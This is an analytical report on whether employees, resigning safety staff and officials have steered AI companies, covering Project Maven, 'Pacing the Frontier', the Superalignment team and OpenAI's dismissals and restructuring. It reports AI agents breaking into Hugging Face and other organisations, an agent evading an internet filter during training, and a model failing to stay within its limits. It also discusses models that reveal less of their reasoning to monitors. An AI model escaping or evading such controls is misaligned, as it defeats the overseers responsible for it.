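The Trust's visible acts so far are appointments, such as that of Narasimhan as a director, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. There is no public evidence that the trustees or their directors have stopped a training run, delayed a launch or added a safeguard that management did not want. The lack of such evidence is only a weak sign that they have no influence, because Anthropic expected them to focus on rare, extreme risks rather than ordinary business, and they give their advice in private. Amodei may also drop a plan because he expects the Trust's directors to object, without anyone outside the company knowing.

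The appointments are hard to interpret because each new director might have changed what the board did, or might have been someone the founders would gladly have chosen. The Trust would provide clearer evidence if it appointed a director whom management opposed, or refused to reappoint one who had voted for a risky launch. It could also publish, after a delay, the advance notices it had received and whether it had objected to any.

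## Case evidence: collective action by employees

OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees acting together can reverse a board's decision, but they were defending their chief executive rather than asking for safer research. Employees of AI companies have also organised against their managers. Their best-known success was at Google in 2018, and enough time has passed to see what followed.

### Project Maven

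In 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google took a contract to build software for it. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) values the contract at $9 million and reports that many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion.

Google's part in Maven became public in March 2018. In April employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a petition asking him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 people signed it and a dozen later resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

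Nine Google engineers put a different kind of pressure on the company by refusing to build an "air gap", a physical separation between computers holding government data and all of Google's other machines. Google needed the air gap to compete for secure government contracts. Boag and colleagues say the company didn't want to alienate the engineers or work around them, because other employees respected them.

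On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. One of the protesters wrote in an email that Greene had also ruled out similar contracts, according to The Star's *Google staff AI revolt jeopardises Pentagon cloud deals* (2018). A week later Google published its AI Principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI.

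Google's decision not to renew its Pentagon contract is some of the best evidence that employees have steered an AI company. The decision came about two months after the petition, and no accident or new law had given Google another reason to leave. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. Microsoft kept bidding for JEDI despite a letter from its own employees, so the industry was not turning away from military work of its own accord. Google's withdrawal from JEDI is weaker evidence, because Google was already at a serious disadvantage without an air gap. However, it lacked one partly because its engineers had refused to build it.

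The employees got less than they asked for. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and its new promise ruled out work on weapons but not all military work.

### How long the gain lasted

Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). When news of the deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number of signatories later reached about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

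The new contract says that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants.

So Google's employees did steer the company, but only for some years. This fits the theory's prediction that gains will weaken as competition raises their cost. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and the chance of larger ones. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. However, Google dropped its pledge a year before the Pentagon did this, so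 fear of the same punishment can't have been the reason.

Employees had also become less able to put pressure on the company. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She thought layoffs had reduced employees' influence too. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues hadn't heard of the 2026 contract because managers had never clearly told them about it. It's hard to say how much of the reversal came from employees' weaker position and how much from the more serious consequences of refusing, because the two changed together.

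Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter urging both companies to resist the Pentagon's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies later signed deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI then faced protests from its own staff, the resignation of at least one senior employee, and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI's employees may have achieved more than Google's because customers were leaving at the same time.

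### Studies of many protests

The Maven protest is famous because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such protests succeed. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) searched news archives for collective action by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. They catalogued more than 300 actions, of which 25 involved AI, and ten of these opposed particular contracts. The searches were in English, and 58 per cent of the actions took place at seven American companies.

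Nedzhvetskaya and Tan tried to catalogue protests of every kind, successful or not. But a petition that a company ignores is probably less likely to reach a newspaper than one that ends a contract. Suppose employees start 100 petitions and 10 succeed. If newspapers report 8 of the successes and 18 of the 90 failures, a researcher will find 8 successes among 26 petitions, or 31 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Newspapers also miss quiet successes, such as a manager who drops a plan after a conversation with her team.

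Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions on ethical issues from the same archive. Almost half (73) were letters or petitions, and only 11 were protest strikes. Boag and colleagues chose three campaigns to describe in detail, including Maven, because all three had succeeded. In another, 2,843 technology workers pledged in 2016 not to help build a register of Muslims in the United States. Donald Trump's administration never pursued a register, but it might have dropped the idea even without the pledge.

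The most hopeful account is Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which reviews activism by AI researchers from 2013 to 2019 and attributes their successes to a shared culture and scarce skills. Boag and colleagues point out that it discusses only a few prominent cases, and one of these is easy to overrate. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected it of working on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said that it would not do such work. If it had never planned to, this promise did not change its research.

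Belfield also wrote that a larger supply of graduates, a less united community, and a shift from research to more routine work could weaken AI workers. Later evidence suggests that they did lose influence. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers in American newspapers up to March 2025, peaking in the late 2010s. He writes that successes have become rarer, partly because companies punish activists more and sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from staff. However, his count measures protests rather than successes, and he accepts that it may have fallen because editors lost interest. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, also sees less resistance in recent years, but cites Abdalla for this, so the two are not independent.

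Surveys avoid the bias of newspapers, but they record only what people say they would do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent in autumn 2019 to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of it. Fifty-nine per cent supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and 9 per cent opposed it. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

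Far fewer than 31 per cent would probably resign. At Google, resignations over Maven equalled about 0.3 per cent of the petition's signatures. The comparison is rough, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and some of the 31 per cent would only have threatened to resign. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, so many of them would never face this choice at a company. Although 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, Zhang and colleagues asked what people would do about military work, not about a dangerous training run.

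### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They warned that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

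SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026), and Jasmine Wang later gave it as 1,386. More than four-fifths of the signatures were there on the first day, so the organisers had probably been collecting them privately for some time, perhaps since before the break-in became public.

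The signatories were a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes a count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed, or about 4 per cent of the three together. The count relies on approximate staff numbers from LinkedIn, but Wang's guess of 8 to 10 per cent seems high by comparison, unless she was thinking mainly of researchers.

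Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Amodei is not an outsider, and his signature doesn't show that his employees persuaded him. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company and noted that it had pointed to the same need in research it published in June. So it held this view before the statement came out, although employees who later signed may have helped to form it.

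OpenAI also supported the statement as a company. It said the world would need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", and it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company promised to stop or delay anything. The statement did not require them to act, so they gave up almost nothing by agreeing with it.

In thezvi's view, the request was deliberately narrow so that people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed with one another. Nate Soares accused them of "softpedaling" because they never said plainly that AI might destroy civilisation. Governments would have learned more about the danger from a blunter statement, but fewer people would have signed it, and the executives probably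 would not have.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (30 July 2026). On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability set out in its safety policy. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

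On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing Astra.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

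On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that the industry did not need to slow down.

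OpenAI paused work again after another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

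### What caused the pauses

Safety incidents best explain most of the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work after their models broke into other people's systems, and resumed some of it after tightening their controls. Altman blamed the break-in for the first pause, which was embarrassing to admit, when he could have flattered OpenAI by saying it had paused because it listened to its staff.

The timing also makes it less likely that the staff statement caused the first pause. On 29 July, the day after the statement appeared, thezvi cited a recent podcast in which Altman had mentioned a partial halt. OpenAI had therefore almost certainly paused before the statement became public. But its managers could have known the statement was coming, since its chief scientist and chief research officer both signed it.

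Comparing the companies gives a little evidence that pressure from staff didn't drive the pauses. Anthropic's employees were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, but OpenAI stopped more work, after the more serious incident. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, and a company with worried employees may take more care to begin with and so need fewer pauses.

GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been shelved because it failed an internal test. This is weaker evidence against staff influence than it looks, because employees design the tests and someone has to argue that a bad result should delay a launch. It is not publicly known who argued for the delay or whether anyone argued against it.

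Public alarm probably mattered more in September than in July. OpenAI's first pause came soon after it discovered the break-in, before much outside pressure had built up. By the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a US senator had opened an inquiry into the attack and newspapers had covered several more incidents. Another accident would have harmed the company much more by then.

Employees may have had more effect on what executives said. Amodei's title and Altman's reply both used the signatories' phrase, and an executive takes less risk in calling for a slower pace when more than a thousand of the industry's staff have done so. There is no public evidence that this influence lengthened a pause or delayed a launch. The 2026 pauses were short. OpenAI released Astra less than seven weeks after it discovered the break-in, though it later dropped its plan to launch a newer model.

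By early October, the US government had done very little of what the signatories had asked. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Neither agreement gave anyone the means to slow AI development, though an incident channel might one day help governments coordinate a slowdown.

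### Job candidates and automated research

People can also put pressure on an AI company before they join it. A researcher with a job offer is in a strong position for a few weeks, because the company wants her but has not yet hired her. She can ask for a whistleblower protection policy or more staff on the alignment team when she negotiates her salary. If she turns the job down, she can tell the recruiter why. One refusal changes little, but recruiters have to explain to their managers why they lose candidates, and they will notice if many give the same reason.

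Demis Hassabis of DeepMind recommended something similar in 2019, in an interview that Belfield quotes. He advised researchers not to work for companies whose results they disagreed with, and said that because researchers were scarce, "researchers individually have a lot of power". There are anecdotes of candidates winning concessions this way, but nobody seems to have counted them. A company may also agree to something it already planned to do, or make a vague promise that the candidate can't enforce once she has started. She should ask for a specific written commitment before she accepts.

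This leverage depends on how much the company needs its employees. Belfield thought that AI workers could bargain well because their employers could not easily replace them or operate with only a few of them. AI that does research weakens both advantages. If a tenth of the researchers walk out, a company where people do all the research loses about a tenth of its output, while a company where AI does three-quarters of it loses only about a fortieth.

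This has begun to happen, at least by the companies' own measurements. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that protests like the one that ended Google's work on Maven had already become harder to mount as automation cut staff numbers across the industry.

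For a time, automation could make some employees more powerful. If 50 people supervise AI agents that do the work of 1,000, losing ten of those supervisors would seriously harm the company. Safety staff may gain influence while the agents keep escaping, because they are the ones who know how to contain them. But the company can more easily select 50 people for loyalty than 1,000, and more easily pay them enough to stay. It will also need fewer of them as the agents become more reliable.

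Employees who want binding safeguards have a reason to demand them soon, while a walkout would still stop the work. Few signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have publicly threatened a walkout or anything similar.

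## Case evidence: safety staff who object, resign or are dismissed

A safety researcher who thinks her employer is careless may have too few allies for a petition or a walkout. She can stay and do what she can, object, or leave and say why. People who worry about AI disagree about which does the most good, and about whether someone who shares their worries should take such a job.

### Whether to work inside

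In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who runs Redwood Research, imagines an AI company in a hurry that talks about safety but doesn't take seriously the danger that its own models will act against people's intentions. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, and Shlegeris thinks they could reduce the danger substantially by gathering evidence of it, installing safeguards, and researching how to make models trustworthy.

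His argument assumes that the company lets staff start projects without much permission, and that putting up with the ten is easier than firing them. Their safeguards therefore have to use few resources. He sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. The safeguards also can't make anyone else's work harder, or colleagues will remove them. Worried people outside the company will greatly outnumber the ten, and can help by inventing techniques simple enough for the ten to use.

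Readers who replied to Shlegeris doubted these assumptions. One thought that almost every useful safeguard makes other people's work harder, but later allowed that the ten might manage to check records of how staff had used the models. The same reader expected them to get about 0.3 per cent of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure. Others pointed out that the company might keep its teams so separate that the ten couldn't see what their colleagues were building, or decide that such people cause trouble and stop hiring them.

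In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argues that safety researchers should not work at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. He believes that safety research can't keep up with models as they grow more complex, and that methods for understanding and controlling models also help companies to build and sell better ones. Managers can move a safety researcher to other work, and fire her if she refuses. She also works long hours with colleagues paid by the same company, which he thinks is bad for her judgement. The company can point to its safety team when it recruits idealistic engineers, lobbies politicians and advertises to customers.

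The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Ellen had criticised for advertising jobs at these companies, replied that for some people these jobs were the best step available, even outside safety teams. Another reader argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less worried will take it, and the company will still have a safety team to show off. Ellen answers that a whole community could refuse together and withdraw its endorsement, which no individual can do. The reader also suggested that a worried engineer's concerns are harder to dismiss if the engineer builds the models than a safety specialist's, because worrying is the specialist's job.

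Shlegeris and Ellen could both be right. Ten people might install good monitoring while their presence helped the company recruit the engineers who build its next model. Whether they did more good than harm would depend on the size of each effect, and nobody has measured either. Their disagreement also depends on how a company treats safety staff who ask for something expensive, and OpenAI's record provides some evidence about that.

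### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the work.

This was a large commitment, but smaller than many people thought, because it was a share of a fixed amount of computing power. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20 per cent of today's total will be about 7 per cent of the total next year and 2 per cent the year after. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* thought Shlegeris's 3 per cent would probably come to more than OpenAI had promised.

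Citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20 per cent and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had not said in its announcement how much the team would get each year, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall earlier.

Sutskever and Leike both left that month. Sutskever didn't publicly cite safety concerns as a reason. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

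On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike explained his resignation, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member at first, but left in September, when OpenAI said that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. A committee with that power could steer the company. The resignations did not get Superalignment its computing power. Leike's criticism may have led the board to set up the committee sooner, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and had been reforming its governance since the crisis of November 2023.

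### The exit agreements and "Right to Warn"

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his criticism, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused and expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

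Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause above his signature. On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise in return, and dropped the clause from its standard paperwork.

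This is one of the best-supported claims of influence over an AI company. OpenAI had used a written rule for years, then changed it within a week of the disclosure. Anyone could check the evidence by reading the documents, so OpenAI couldn't discount it as the opinion of people with different aims. The main doubt comes from Altman's statement that staff had already been rewriting the paperwork for about a month. Even if that is true, the work would have begun around when Kokotajlo refused to sign, so his refusal might have prompted it. The publicity probably explains why OpenAI also released people who had already left.

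The change was a small concession, because OpenAI gave up a power that it said it had never used. It affected who could criticise the company's research, but it couldn't delay that research or a launch, so it doesn't count as steering.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

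OpenAI made its concession 12 days before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it, although Kokotajlo helped to bring about both. The letter's other requests went further, because they would have given employees a right to tell outsiders things that the company wanted to keep secret. Such a right was still in dispute two years later. In October 2026 the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed urged it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, in a passage that thezvi quotes.

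### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone. According to Fortune (2026), he believed OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were caught in a race.

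International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) says he stayed at OpenAI until July 2026. He therefore spent at most about ten weeks at Anthropic, and his criticism of OpenAI rests on much longer experience.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that his warning was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

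Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Fortune (2026) counted his departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023. It also noted that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company can portray one leaver as ill-informed or bitter, but less easily when the head of the relevant team agrees with him. Hubinger could confirm Coxon's account only because he still worked at Anthropic, which counts in favour of staying.

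Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI had supported it as a company. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him. Hindustan Times puts the executives' support for "pacing" after the resignation, but some of that support came earlier. The promise to let evaluators work inside the companies was new in September. Coxon may have made that promise more urgent, but Amodei might already have been preparing it.

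Politicians mostly used the resignation to support what they already wanted. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists two bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had introduced in July, and a plan to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced five days before Coxon resigned. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of one of the July bills, called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing it. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

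Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of AI companies, while the council considered several AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Few employees receive such an invitation, but there is no public evidence that his resignation led Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a model or change a research plan.

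Outsiders had influenced Coxon. He described METR's late-August report on the Hugging Face attack as a shock and resigned within two weeks. METR had needed help from people inside OpenAI to write it. Its main technical contact there was Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed a month after the report came out.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Investigators can read it to find out why a model misbehaved, as OpenAI's staff did after the Hugging Face attack. In summer 2026 some AI researchers discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose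 members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt to help examine the records of the attack, so Korbak was also in touch with him, through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

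On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI's security staff questioned several employees to find the source of the leak. They asked Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped to popularise the idea of "pacing", to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

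The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

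OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, in a report published by KJZZ, that the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its public statement, it mentioned "a significant breach of trust" that their letter had left out. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself. This is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to something she did with the access. Wang denies passing on the contents of the message.

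Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. A leak had occurred, and the design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors. Police had also recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, which would make any company more suspicious. All three researchers had publicly criticised the industry or OpenAI and kept their jobs. thezvi, whose commentary mostly sides with them, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

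Some evidence also supports the researchers' account. OpenAI dismissed three of its most outspoken safety staff at the same time, while they were opposing a line of research that it had reasons to pursue. In April 2024 it had also dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said at the time that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

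Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a rule that her managers would have overlooked if she had been less troublesome. Balesni has suggested a more innocent possibility. In posts quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation by paranoid people who had slept too little after a difficult summer.

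Neither OpenAI nor, apparently, any independent investigator has published the details that would settle the matter, including what information the three allegedly mishandled, who spoke to The Information, and what OpenAI's rules said about Signal. Greenblatt denies being the source, and METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals. It would also help to know what happened to the other employees OpenAI questioned. If some of them had used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently. It might have a good reason, such as evidence that only these three had discussed Astra's design.

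The researchers then tried to use the dismissals to get commitments from OpenAI. They addressed their letter of 8 October to the company's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They worried that OpenAI might use their case as an excuse to end its work with outside auditors. OpenAI endorsed their recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. As thezvi observes, OpenAI would have expressed support for these requests whether or not it meant to carry them out.

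The dismissals may also have made employees more careful about whom they talk to. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to speak to outside organisations or raise concerns. He is an interested party, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Even if OpenAI did not retaliate, employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may avoid doing anything similar, including having conversations that OpenAI permits. Wang fears that employees will not tell auditors what is really going on. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the letter's complaint that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

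### What the companies gave up

The demands that would have required the most from OpenAI failed. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team money and staff, the fourth of the five levels of effect, but did not deliver all of it. Balesni and Korbak wanted OpenAI to rule out a kind of architecture, a change in research direction and so the fifth level. OpenAI publicly endorsed the aim but has not announced that it will give up such designs.

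The exit agreements were a procedure, which is the third level, and OpenAI changed them quickly because they were embarrassing and easy to drop. The Safety and Security Committee is at the same level and matters more because it can delay a launch, but there is much weaker evidence that Leike's resignation led to it. Coxon may have contributed to public statements and to promises of access for evaluators, which are the two lowest levels. The dismissals of 2026 led to another public statement, and may have reduced access by making employees afraid to talk.

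These cases probably make working inside a company look less useful than it is. Newspapers report on employees who resign or lose their jobs, but usually not on those who persuade a colleague to add a monitoring tool. Superalignment's failure is also compatible with Shlegeris's argument, because he expects a careless company to tolerate only safeguards that require very little of it.

The 2026 dismissals are a more serious problem for him. In his plan, outsiders develop techniques and the ten people inside put them to use, so the two groups have to talk. He credits many of the ideas behind the plan to conversations with Greenblatt, the outsider whose contact with OpenAI's staff became part of the case against them. If employees believe they could lose their jobs over such contact, outsiders will find it harder to learn what the company needs, and the ten will have to invent more of their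 safeguards themselves. Written rules on what staff may discuss, with whom and through which channels would make the arrangement safer for both sides.

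## Case evidence: attorneys general, courts and legislatures

Outsiders who can't persuade a company may still persuade an official who can give it orders. For OpenAI, those officials include the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, whose duties include protecting the assets of charities. OpenAI began as a charity, so when it wanted to free its business from the nonprofit's control, it could do so only if neither attorney general objected.

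### The plan of December 2024

In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business and had a right to all its profits above a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment. On 27 December OpenAI (2024) published a plan to change this. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would survive, but Fortune (2024) reported that it would no longer control the business.

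Former staff objected almost at once. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a rich nonprofit would leave the business too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, also criticised the plan.

In April 2025 ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and others asked both attorneys general, in an open letter called "Not For Private Gain", to keep the nonprofit in control. A coalition of Californian charities and community groups instead wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to go to independent nonprofits. According to The News International, OpenAI's competitor Meta urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the plan. Elon Musk, who by then owned the rival AI company xAI, was suing to stop it.

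On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all and would also be a large shareholder. The two attorneys general then spent almost six months negotiating the details.

### The settlement of October 2025

The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the new corporation, worth roughly 130 billion dollars, and the sole right to appoint its directors. In a signed memorandum, the California Attorney General (2025) also obtained these commitments:

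- The corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- Senior managers will meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee will be available twice a year.
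- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the corporation's mission, a change of control, or a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change and send the nonprofit the bill.

OpenAI can't withdraw from the memorandum without California's consent, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. This makes the memorandum much stronger than a promise on a company's website. But the right to notice doesn't include a veto, so if OpenAI announced that it was changing its mission, Bonta's office would have three weeks to find a legal reason to stop it.

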